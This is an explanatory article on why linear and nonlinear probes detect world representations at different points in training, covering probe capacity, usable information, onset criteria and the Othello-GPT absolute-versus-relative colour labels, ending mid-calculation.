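# Why linear and nonlinear probes give different onset times for world representations

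## What are probes, world representations and onset times?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the world from a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. If the probe succeeds on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about that property. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. Researchers also train probes on copies of a network saved during its training to find out when the information first becomes readable. A nonlinear probe may detect a property well before a linear probe does, or the linear probe may never detect it.

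Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained on the board game Othello, where the "world" is a board of 64 squares. A short program can work out the true state of each square after any list of moves.

### The network and its training

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or moves in a game, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Training starts with random weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. At each training step, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next in a batch of examples, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probabilities of those tokens. A training run can take a million steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at a particular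 step.

Inside a transformer, each token first becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer reads the stream, computes a result and adds that result back in. It does so in two parts. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one, and a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what has gathered at that position. In symbols, with x for the residual stream at one position:

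x (after attention) = x + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

x (after the layer) = x (after attention) + the MLP's output

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. Most probes discussed here take the residual stream after a chosen layer as input.

### Othello and its hidden board

Othello begins with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares. Black moves first, and then the players alternate. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means that the new disc and another of the same colour must enclose a straight row of the opponent's discs horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Every outflanked disc then flips to the mover's colour. A player who cannot outflank any discs loses the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

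Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and its main training set held 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The input doesn't include the disc colours, the board or the rules. Even so, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

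Whether a move is legal depends on facts that are not explicit in the move list. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) breaks legality into three conditions: the square must be empty, the move must flank opposing discs, and it must be that player's turn. The first is easy to check from the list, since a square is occupied once its token has appeared. Flanking is harder to check because discs keep changing colour. Whose turn it is also has to be inferred, because none of the 60 tokens marks a forfeited turn.

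The square D4 shows the problem after two moves. It starts with a white disc. Black opens at C4, which encloses D4 between two black discs and turns it black. White replies at C3, which encloses D4 on a diagonal and turns it white again. The network's whole input at this point is "C4, C3". D4 is not in the list, and as a centre square it has no token, so finding its colour requires working through the flips.

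The board is therefore a world state, a hidden situation underlying the input sequence. The network could compute it to improve its predictions, but the training objective doesn't require this. Probes test whether the network's activations contain the world state.

Each square on the board can have an absolute label (black, white or empty) or a relative label (mine, yours or empty, from the view of the player about to move). In the example, D4 goes from white to black to white, but its relative label is "yours" at all three moments because the disc always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. The two kinds of label give the same information about the board if you know whose turn it is.

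### Two kinds of probe

For a single square, a linear probe has the formula

p = softmax(Wx)

where x is the residual stream, here 512 numbers, and W holds one list of 512 weights for each of the three labels. Multiplying and adding gives each label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and the label with the highest score is the probe's answer. The probe has 1,536 weights in all.

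The usual nonlinear probe is a small MLP with one hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ first forms several weighted sums of the activations, called hidden units. ReLU replaces every negative result with zero, and W₁ computes the label scores from the results. ReLU lets the probe extract information that is in the activations but that no weighted sum of them can extract. For example, suppose two activations, a and b, are each either +1 or −1, and the label to predict is whether they match. A weighted sum of a and b takes opposite signs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so a linear probe that gets one of these matching cases right gets the other wrong. A nonlinear probe can solve this with four hidden units. ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b) add up to 2 when the activations match and to 0 when they differ, and ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) do the reverse.

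The number of hidden units largely determines the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a function it can learn. With 128 hidden units, a probe for one square has 65,920 weights, about 43 times as many as the linear probe.

### Training one probe

To probe the residual stream after the fifth layer for the state of square C3, for example, a researcher runs the fully trained network on many games and stores the 512 activations at each position in each game. An ordinary Othello program replays the same games and labels C3 at each position. In one game, C3 might be empty after the first move and white after the second. Each activation vector is then paired with the correct label for C3.

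Training then adjusts the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The network's weights stay fixed, so whatever the probe finds was already computable from the activations.

Probes are judged by their accuracy on held-out data. Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of their pairs of activations and labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested on 1,000 whole games that the probe had not been trained on. This is a stricter test, because neighbouring positions in a game have nearly the same board. Repeating the procedure for every square takes little compute. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained 64 separate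 three-way classifiers on 100,000 sequences, and stopped early if accuracy on the held-out fifth no longer improved. Averaging over the squares gives one accuracy for the board at a given layer.

A probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline. By Li and colleagues' count, a rule that always answers "empty" is wrong on 52.95% of squares, so it is right on nearly half of them without using any activations. Garg (2026) makes the general point in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score can't be interpreted without knowing how well simple inputs already predict the answer. Researchers therefore add a control, which shows how well a probe scores when the network has not computed the state. A common control is the same kind of probe trained on the activations of a network with random weights. Even a high score doesn't show that the network uses the information for its own predictions, because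 the probe is separate from the network.

### From one probe to an onset time

A checkpoint study repeats this procedure on copies of a model saved during training. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa for a million steps and saved a checkpoint every 20,000 steps, with extra ones during the first 12,800, for a total of about 62. They probed each checkpoint for grammar, facts, common sense and reasoning, then plotted the scores against the training step. On a group of linguistic tasks probed with linear classifiers, 97% of the overall improvement came within the first 20% of training, while facts and common sense took longer.

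Researchers normally train a new probe at each checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, distinguish this from fitting a probe once and applying it unchanged to other checkpoints, and the two methods gave different curves in their measurements. This is unsurprising given the transformer's structure. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the network's behaviour. The directions that encode the board at step 10,000 may therefore have moved by step 50,000, and a probe fitted at step 10,000 would then fail even though the information was still there. In some settings, the correct answers also change during training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained its probes every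 million steps of an agent's experience because the concepts described the agent's own behaviour, which training was changing.

The onset time is the first saved training step t at which the probe's score meets a stated criterion, such as a held-out accuracy A(t) of at least c. It depends on the probe, the layer, the labels and the criterion, which may be a fixed accuracy or, as in Liu and colleagues' study, a percentage of the best score in the run. The spacing of the checkpoints also limits its precision. If checkpoints are 20,000 steps apart, an onset of 40,000 means that the score first met the criterion after step 20,000 and no later than step 40,000.

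Probe accuracy can also fall as training continues. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), linear probes recovered an agent's hidden goals from the deeper layers of a six-layer transformer, but their accuracy near the output fell after more than 100,000 training steps. Many studies also include a checkpoint at step 0. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues fitted linear probes at 32 checkpoints of a language model and used the one at step 0 to find out what a probe could decode before training.

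### Two curves from one run

A researcher can train both kinds of probe on every checkpoint. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, took a snapshot of a program-writing model every 4,000 steps, or about every 5% of its training, and fitted a linear probe and two MLPs of different depths to each one. The table below illustrates such a comparison with invented numbers.

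| Training step | Linear probe accuracy | Nonlinear probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 62% | 72% |
| 20,000 | 65% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 70% | 93% |
| 40,000 | 78% | 95% |
| 50,000 | 88% | 96% |
| 60,000 | 92% | 97% |

With a criterion of 85%, the nonlinear probe's onset is step 20,000 and the linear probe's is step 50,000. At 95%, the nonlinear probe's onset moves to step 40,000 and the linear probe has none. Each row of the table shows the gap in accuracy between the probes at one step, which is 21 percentage points at step 20,000 and only 5 at the end. The gap in time is the number of steps between the rows where each probe first reaches the criterion, which is 30,000 at 85%. A study of a finished network provides only the last row, which many different training histories could produce.

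A common reading of the accuracy gap, found for example in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), is that the network represents the property in a nonlinear way. Three more specific explanations could account for a gap in onset times:

- **Mismatched labels.** The network may hold the state in a linear form from the start, but in different terms from the researcher's labels, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, illustrate with the choice between absolute and relative colours in Othello.
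- **Computation by the probe.** The activations may contain only ingredients, such as a record of the moves so far, from which a nonlinear probe learns to work out part of the state itself.
- **Linearization.** The network may first hold the state in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read, and further training may then change that form into one that a linear probe can read too.

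## Does a nonlinear probe have to detect the state first?

If both probes have enough data and are trained well, a nonlinear probe should reach a given accuracy no later than a linear one, because it can compute any function the linear probe can, and more. The order of the two onsets is therefore almost fixed in advance and is weak evidence about the network. The size and cause of the gap are more informative, although the size depends partly on the researcher's choice of probe and criterion.

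### Copying a linear probe

Because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, any number z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z): for z = 3 this is 3 − 0, and for z = −3 it is 0 − 3. The same holds for each score that a linear probe computes:

Wx = ReLU(Wx) − ReLU(−Wx)

A nonlinear probe needs only six hidden units to reproduce a linear probe for the three labels of an Othello square. Three units compute the linear probe's scores, three compute the same scores with the sign reversed, and the output weights subtract one set from the other. A probe with 128 hidden units has 122 left for patterns that no weighted sum can capture.

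The copy works at every checkpoint, including step 0, because it doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. If the nonlinear probe's accuracy is at least as high as the linear probe's at every step, then by the time the linear probe reaches a threshold c, the nonlinear probe has reached it too:

onset (nonlinear) ≤ onset (linear)

The argument requires both probes to use the same layer, labels, examples and threshold, and it strictly applies only to the best probe of each kind. Training minimizes cross-entropy loss, and a probe with slightly lower loss occasionally has slightly lower accuracy, so the linear probe can be slightly more accurate than the nonlinear one even when training goes well.

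### When linear probes score higher

Larger reversals can happen when data are scarce. A probe with many weights can overfit, learning accidental patterns in its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Nonlinear probes are also harder to train, since gradient descent can settle on a solution worse than the linear copy.

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on OpenVLA, a model with seven billion weights that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions. The probes predicted how the model's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 time steps. These targets are continuous, so the probes were scored not by accuracy but by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. Linear probes scored higher than MLPs in 42 of 48 comparisons, but at the 95% level they won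 only 13, and the differences in the other 35 were within the margin of error.

Molinari and colleagues read this as some evidence that OpenVLA represents these changes linearly. A linear representation would explain the ties, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the MLPs did worse, because an MLP could have learned the same function as the winning linear probe. Overfitting is a more likely reason. Molinari and colleagues had data from only 400 episodes, about 67,000 time steps, and they acknowledge that this may have put the MLPs at a disadvantage. The MLPs' hidden layers were twice as wide as their inputs, so a probe with 4,096 input activations has about 33.6 million weights in its first layer.

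*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports a similar reversal. A linear classifier scored 0.359 on a measure of spatial relations and an MLP scored 0.218, both using vectors that recorded only which words a text contained.

Both results are gaps in score, not in onset time. But if the same gap appeared at checkpoints with scores near the threshold, the linear probe's onset could come first.

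### Probes of unlimited capacity

A sufficiently powerful probe would detect the state before training began. So although the most powerful probe available would detect the state earliest, according to the nesting argument, that is not a reason to prefer it.

If a network produces a different activation vector for every list of Othello moves, then some function can recover the moves from the vector, replay the game and output the board. A probe of unlimited capacity could learn this function and score 100%, even if the network had learned nothing.

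Untrained transformers almost always meet the condition. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied transformers that predict each token from the ones before it. They proved that if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, two different inputs have zero probability of producing the same final vector at the last token. This remains true after any finite number of training steps. The proof requires smooth components, and its exceptions would have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two inputs with the same vector.

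An unlimited probe would therefore have an onset of step 0 for the board and for every other property that the moves determine, such as whether the number of black discs is prime. Because the onset is the same for all these properties, it can't show when the network learned any of them.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made the equivalent argument about language. They used mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another without any limit on computation. Processing an input can't add information about a label, so the activations hold no more than the input does. If the input can also be recovered from the activations, they hold no less. In Othello this gives:

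I(board; activations) = I(board; moves)

The right-hand side doesn't involve the network. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network's representation of it. They suggested that researchers should instead study how easy the information is to extract, but left open how to define ease of extraction.

In practice, nonlinear probes have limited capacity and data, so they fall between a linear probe and an unlimited one. Adding hidden units can only move the nonlinear onset earlier, provided there is enough data to train them. The linear onset stays where it was, so the gap can grow without any change in the network being probed.

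### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure of information that takes the limits of the probe into account. The definition starts with a set V of allowed predictors, called a predictive family. V could contain all linear probes, for example, or all MLPs with 128 hidden units. For activations X and a label Y, the usable information is:

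I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

- **H_V(Y)** is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve without seeing the activations. The best it can do is to give each label its overall frequency as a probability.
- **H_V(Y|X)** is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve when it does see the activations.
- **I_V(X→Y)** is the reduction in loss due to the activations. It is in bits if the logarithm in the loss has base 2.

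In the earlier example, the probe predicts whether two activations, a and b, match. If all four combinations of +1 and −1 are equally common, the best prediction without seeing the activations is 50% for each answer, which has a loss of 1 bit. No linear probe can do better even when it sees a and b, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. A ReLU probe with four hidden units can bring its loss as close to zero as you like, so the usable information for that family is 1 bit.

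Now suppose further training adds a third activation equal to a × b. The total information about the label is still 1 bit, but all of it is now linearly usable. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages, which contain as much information as the plain text but are almost useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about highly nonlinear representations, which may contain a lot of information about a label even though a linear predictor can use little of it.

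In these terms, the nesting argument is that if a family N contains every predictor in a family L, then H_N(Y|X) ≤ H_L(Y|X), because minimizing over more predictors can't give a higher value. When the predictors include a constant term, H_V(Y) is the same for both families, so there is at least as much usable information under N as under L.

In practice, researchers have to estimate these quantities from a limited number of examples, N. Xu and colleagues showed that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error in the estimate computed directly from those examples is at most:

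4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

Here B limits how large the log-probabilities can be, and R measures how easily the family can fit random noise. R is larger for more flexible families, which overfit more easily. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error limit takes about four times as many examples.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that training a probe with the cross-entropy loss and testing it on new data is a way to estimate usable information. The paper describes the choice of probe family V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. An onset time is therefore always relative to V.

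Usable information can also decrease later in training. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) numbered ten classes of image and trained a classifier to report only whether an image's class number was odd or even. They used a small neural network as the probe. Usable information about the exact class first increased in the classifier's last layer, even though the task didn't require it, then fell around the hundredth pass through the training data. A probe's score can therefore drop back below the onset criterion.

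### How the criterion changes the gap

Even with both probes fixed, the gap between their onset times depends on the criterion for onset. As an invented example, suppose both probes have an accuracy of 50% until step 20,000. Between steps 20,000 and 60,000, the linear probe's accuracy rises steadily to 80% and the nonlinear probe's to 98%. The table gives the onsets under several criteria.

| Criterion | Linear onset | Nonlinear onset | Linear minus nonlinear |
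|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accuracy | 33,300 | 28,300 | 5,000 |
| 75% accuracy | 53,300 | 40,800 | 12,500 |
| 90% accuracy | none | 53,300 | undefined |
| Half of the probe's own rise | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 90% of the probe's own maximum | 49,300 | 51,800 | −2,500 |

The linear probe gains 0.75 percentage points every 1,000 steps and the nonlinear probe gains 1.2. Each has to gain 25 points to reach 75%, which takes the linear probe 33,300 steps and the nonlinear probe 20,800. For thresholds up to 80%, each extra point adds 500 steps to the gap.

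Half of the linear probe's rise is 15 points, so its halfway mark is 65%. The nonlinear probe's is 74%, and both probes reach their halfway marks at step 40,000. In this example, the two curves differ only in height, so the gap between when they reach 75% isn't evidence that linear information appeared later. If the linear probe had instead risen from 50% to 80% between steps 40,000 and 80,000, its halfway point would be step 60,000, and the half-rise criterion would show a delay of 20,000 steps.

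Criteria based on each probe's own curve have problems too. The half-rise onset depends on where the run ends. If training continued and the linear probe's score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 98% at step 84,000. The halfway mark would then be 74%, and the half-rise onset would move from step 40,000 to step 52,000, even though the earlier scores had not changed.

The last row of the table sets each probe's threshold as a percentage of its own best score, the measure that Liu and colleagues applied to RoBERTa. This puts the linear onset first, because 90% of the linear probe's maximum is only 72%, while the nonlinear probe has to reach 88.2%. The guarantee about the order of the onsets holds only when both probes have the same threshold. The measure can also give an onset for something the model never learned. On one of Liu and colleagues' reasoning tasks, choosing between words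 such as "always" and "never", RoBERTa scored highest before training started.

Another option is to define onset as the point where a curve starts to rise. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did this for attention heads that help a model continue repeated sequences. They fitted connected straight lines to each head-score curve and used the first bend as the time of emergence. In the invented example, this method would give step 20,000 for both probes.

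The onset time can also depend on the score used. Aoyama and colleagues tracked four measures in one training run, and the model's accuracy rose slightly later than the other three. Accuracy improves only when the correct token becomes the model's top choice, so the correct token can move from last place to second without changing the accuracy. Similarly, a probe's probability for the correct colour of a square could rise from 10% to 45% while another label was still more probable. The probe's loss would fall but its accuracy would stay the same, so an onset based on usable information could come earlier than one based on accuracy.

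### How the dataset changes the onset

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured onsets in OLMo-2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. It tested 37 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, from the first 36,000 training steps. The study used only linear probes, so it can't compare linear and nonlinear onsets, but it shows how much a linear onset can depend on the test sentences.

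At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a sentence and trained a separate linear probe on each of the 16 layers. The onset was the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached 70%. Guessing would give 50%. Four sets of sentence pairs tested different distinctions:

| Distinction | Example of the contrast | Onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from words alone |
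|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 1,000 | 96% | 86% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 98% | 80% |
| Moral meaning in context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 5,000 | 77% | 63% |
| Grammar | correct or incorrect word order | 6,000 | 77% | 59% |

The last column comes from a simple classifier that saw which words a sentence contained but not their order. The better it did on a dataset, the earlier the probe's onset was. The order of the onsets could therefore reflect how much the individual words reveal, and Reblitz-Richardson cautions against treating that order as evidence of when the model learned to combine words. The effect can be large, as the onsets for the two moral datasets were 4,000 steps apart. The threshold also matters, since the probes for context and grammar ended the run below 80%.

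The onset for moral meaning in context was also imprecise. The study split the sentences into training and test sets in four ways, and the onset was step 4,000 for two of these splits and step 7,000 for the other two. In a stricter test, the study used the same sentences but trained the probe on three kinds of contrast and tested it on a fourth. Accuracy passed 70% by step 3,000 and was 85% in the fully trained model, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only the words. This result is much better evidence that the activations capture meaning in context.

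On the moral-words dataset, the average accuracy of linear probes rose from 59% at step 0 to 94% at step 4,000, then only to 95% by step 36,000. Accuracy this close to 100% can't show much further change in the representation. A nonlinear probe could score at most about 5 percentage points higher.

To look for changes after this point, Reblitz-Richardson introduced a measure called fragility, which is the smallest amount of random noise that pushes a trained probe's accuracy below 60% when added to the test activations. A low value means that the probe separates the two classes only narrowly or relies on a few easily disturbed activations. Averaged over the layers, this noise level fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy hardly changed.

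Most of that fall was an effect of scale. Noise of a fixed size disturbs small activations more than large ones, and typical activations were about eight times larger in the late layers than in the early ones. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations in each layer to the same typical size, the critical noise level stayed nearly flat, going from 13.8 at step 4,000 to 15.0 at step 36,000.

Fragility did differ between models in a separate experiment, where the step-1,000 checkpoint was trained further on three collections of text: repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", stories with morals, and ordinary prose. The best probe accuracy was between 74% and 75% for all three, but the critical noise level, after correction for scale, was 1.37 for the model trained on moral statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between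 the stories and the moral statements ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so that difference was barely distinguishable from zero.

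## What causes the gap in Othello-playing transformers?

In fully trained Othello networks, the gap in accuracy between linear and nonlinear probes comes mainly from the labels. Linear probes do badly at classifying squares as black, white or empty, but they classify them almost perfectly as mine, yours or empty. The networks store the board in the second form, and converting it to the first takes a multiplication that a linear probe can't do. Longer training wouldn't necessarily close a gap caused by the labels. These measurements all come from finished networks, so they show a difference in accuracy but not in onset time.

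### Probes with absolute labels

The gap first appeared in the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues that introduced Othello-GPT. They applied both kinds of probe after each of the network's eight layers, using absolute labels, and did the same with an untrained network with random weights. The first four columns of error rates below are theirs. The last column comes from Nanda and colleagues, who later probed the same trained network with relative labels.

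| After layer | Linear, absolute, random network | Linear, absolute, trained network | Nonlinear, absolute, random network | Nonlinear, absolute, trained network | Linear, relative, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 21.9% | 25.5% | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 20.5% | 25.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 20.4% | 25.5% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 28.0% | 20.6% | 25.8% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
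| 5 | 28.3% | 21.1% | 26.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 28.5% | 21.6% | 26.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 26.2% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 28.9% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

With absolute labels, the linear probe's error was 5 to 7 percentage points lower on the trained network than on the random one, and it never fell below 20%. The nonlinear probe's error was 14 to 25 points lower and reached 1.7% after layer 7. Chance variation can't explain this difference between the probes, because Li and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds and no error rate had a standard deviation above 0.1 points. They concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear in an essential way.

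They found the same pattern in a second network, which learned from about 112,000 games between human experts. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the main network. Linear probes had error rates of 23.6% to 24.3% and nonlinear probes 9.4% to 12.8%, and the gap between them was smaller than in the main network at six of the eight layers. This weaker network learned from different games, so it can't be treated as an earlier stage of the main one.

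An appendix to the paper plots the nonlinear probe's accuracy against the layer and the number of hidden units in the probe. The plots resemble training curves because Li and colleagues adapted the layout from a study of the chess program AlphaZero, replacing training time on one axis with the number of hidden units. Accuracy rises with the number of hidden units, so the plots show how probe capacity affects accuracy on a fully trained network.

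A second set of plots shows probe accuracy against the number of moves since a square last changed. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had been in their current state for a while, but not too long. Li and colleagues interpret this as a delay before the network registers a change, followed by gradual forgetting, both within a single game.

The paper reports probe results only for random and final weights. Before training, both probes misclassify about a quarter of the squares. If onset means reaching 90% accuracy, the nonlinear probe after layer 7 must reach it at some point during training, while the linear probe has not reached it by the end.

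### Probes with relative labels

Nanda and colleagues kept the network and the linear probe but changed the labels to mine, yours and empty. The linear probe's error fell to 9.1% after the first layer and 0.4% after the seventh. At every layer, its error was lower than the nonlinear probe's error with absolute labels. This is possible because the best nonlinear probe is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the best linear one only when both use the same labels.

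Earlier researchers inferred whose turn it was from whether the move number was odd or even. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin points out that this is too simple, because forfeited turns break the alternation between players. Baldwin instead labelled each board according to the player actually due to move. On a new network trained on 5 million games, linear probes using these labels were more than 97% accurate after each of the last four layers.

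The relative-label accuracies in Nanda and colleagues' paper appear to be shifted by one layer relative to the rest of their table. The first, 90.9%, is in the column for the residual stream before any layer, where the stream contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. That isn't enough information to determine the colours on most of the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained linear probes on an eight-layer Othello network and got 90.8% after the first layer. Their figures for all eight layers match Nanda and colleagues' to within 0.1 points if Nanda and colleagues' row starts at layer 1, so the table above starts it there.

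The random-network control in the same paper is also hard to interpret. Linear probes on a network with random weights scored only 34% to 37%, whereas Li and colleagues' equivalent probes scored 71% to 73%. Always answering "empty" would score about 47%, so the control probes did worse than a constant guess and about as well as choosing among the three labels at random. Nanda and colleagues don't explain why. The comparison with 34% exaggerates how much of the relative-label accuracy comes from training.

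Garg made the most direct comparison, fitting linear and nonlinear probes to Li and colleagues' released network with both kinds of label. For each combination of probe and label, Garg chose the best layer on one set of games and measured accuracy on another.

| Labels | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Relative | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The nonlinear probe is 14.7 points more accurate than the linear probe with absolute labels, but the gap disappears with relative labels. If the network had stored the board in a form that was nonlinear under both kinds of label, the nonlinear probe should have been more accurate with both.

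Garg's 89.2% is well below the 98.3% that Li and colleagues reached with the same network and labels. Garg used only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than they did. The same amount of data was enough to reach 98.5% with relative labels, so absolute labels appear to be harder to learn even for a nonlinear probe. In a checkpoint study with little data, this difficulty could delay the nonlinear onset as well as the linear one.

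The network's attention heads also provide evidence that it works in relative terms. Nanda and colleagues found heads that read only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that read only from the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues found such heads even in a network with a single layer. The smallest network they trained, with one layer and one attention head, still made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the relative board from it about as well as from the first layer of a larger network.

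Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, studied the question without board probes. For each of the 2,048 neurons (hidden units) in a layer's MLP, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the true board. The questions were about whether squares were mine, yours or empty, which square the last move had filled and which discs it had flipped. In layer 5, trees of at most four levels explained more than 70% of the variation in each of 913 neurons, so simple rules in relative terms describe nearly half of the layer. The researchers didn't try the same trees with absolute colours, so their result shows that relative labels work well but not how much better they are than absolute ones.

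Relative labels suit the task because the legal moves stay the same if you swap the colour of every disc and the player to move. A network that stores the board in relative terms can therefore use the same weights for both players, while one that stores absolute colours would need to combine those colours with whose turn it is each time it worked out a flanking move.

### Why colour is a product

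For an occupied square, let a be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let b be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. There are four possible combinations:

| Owner of the disc | Player to move | a | b | Colour of the disc | a × b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | +1 | +1 | black | +1 | 2 |
| Mine | White | +1 | −1 | white | −1 | 0 |
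| Yours | Black | −1 | +1 | white | −1 | 0 |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | black | +1 | −2 |

The product ab is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. In the earlier D4 example, a stays at −1 while b goes from +1 to −1 and back, so the product changes sign each time the disc changes colour. Predicting the colour from a and b is therefore the matching problem from the first section, which no linear probe can fully solve.

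If the network stores a and b along two separate directions, a linear probe with a constant term could still classify three of the four combinations correctly by separating one of them from the rest. Training doesn't produce this probe, because the cross-entropy loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes on the fourth combination. When the four combinations are equally common, the loss is lowest if the probe ignores a and b and gives each colour a probability of 50%.

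A nonlinear probe can calculate the product from the sum. The last column of the table is 2 or −2 for black discs and 0 for white ones, so ignoring the sign and subtracting 1 gives the right answer:

ab = |a + b| − 1 = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

Two hidden units are enough if the probe can also subtract a constant. The four-unit solution to the matching problem in the first section gives the same result without a constant. The formula also covers empty squares if a is 0 for them, since it then gives |b| − 1 = 0. Its output is a single number that is +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, and the probe's output weights can turn this number into scores for the three labels.

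This account works only if probes can recover whose turn it is as well as the relative board. Baldwin trained linear probes to predict the next player, and they were more than 99% accurate. Unlike Li and colleagues' network, Baldwin's had an extra token for a forfeited turn, which made the task easier.

In the blog post *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Adam Karvonen credits Nanda with suggesting that the nonlinear probe combines the facts "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour". This combination is called exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The suggestion fits the accuracy figures, but we can't tell from them what the probe's hidden units compute.

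The argument also works in reverse. Multiplying the colour by b gives a, because b × b is always 1. If the network had stored the absolute colour and the turn, a linear probe would have succeeded with absolute labels and failed with relative ones. Since the two kinds of label are symmetrical in this way, the probe's success with only relative labels is evidence about what the network stores.

This also means that a representation is linear or nonlinear only relative to a choice of label. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the square of a distance. Its representation would be linear for someone probing for squared distance but nonlinear for someone probing for distance.

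### Checking the explanation against the error rates

The product explanation also predicts roughly how often a linear probe should be wrong with absolute labels. The calculation below is rough and does not come from any of the papers.

Othello starts with four discs, and each move adds one. Averaged over the positions after moves 1 to 59, the board has 34 discs, so about 53% of its 64 squares are occupied. A probe that always knows which squares are occupied, but has to guess the colour of each disc, is wrong on half of the occupied squares:

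53% ÷ 2 ≈ 26.5%

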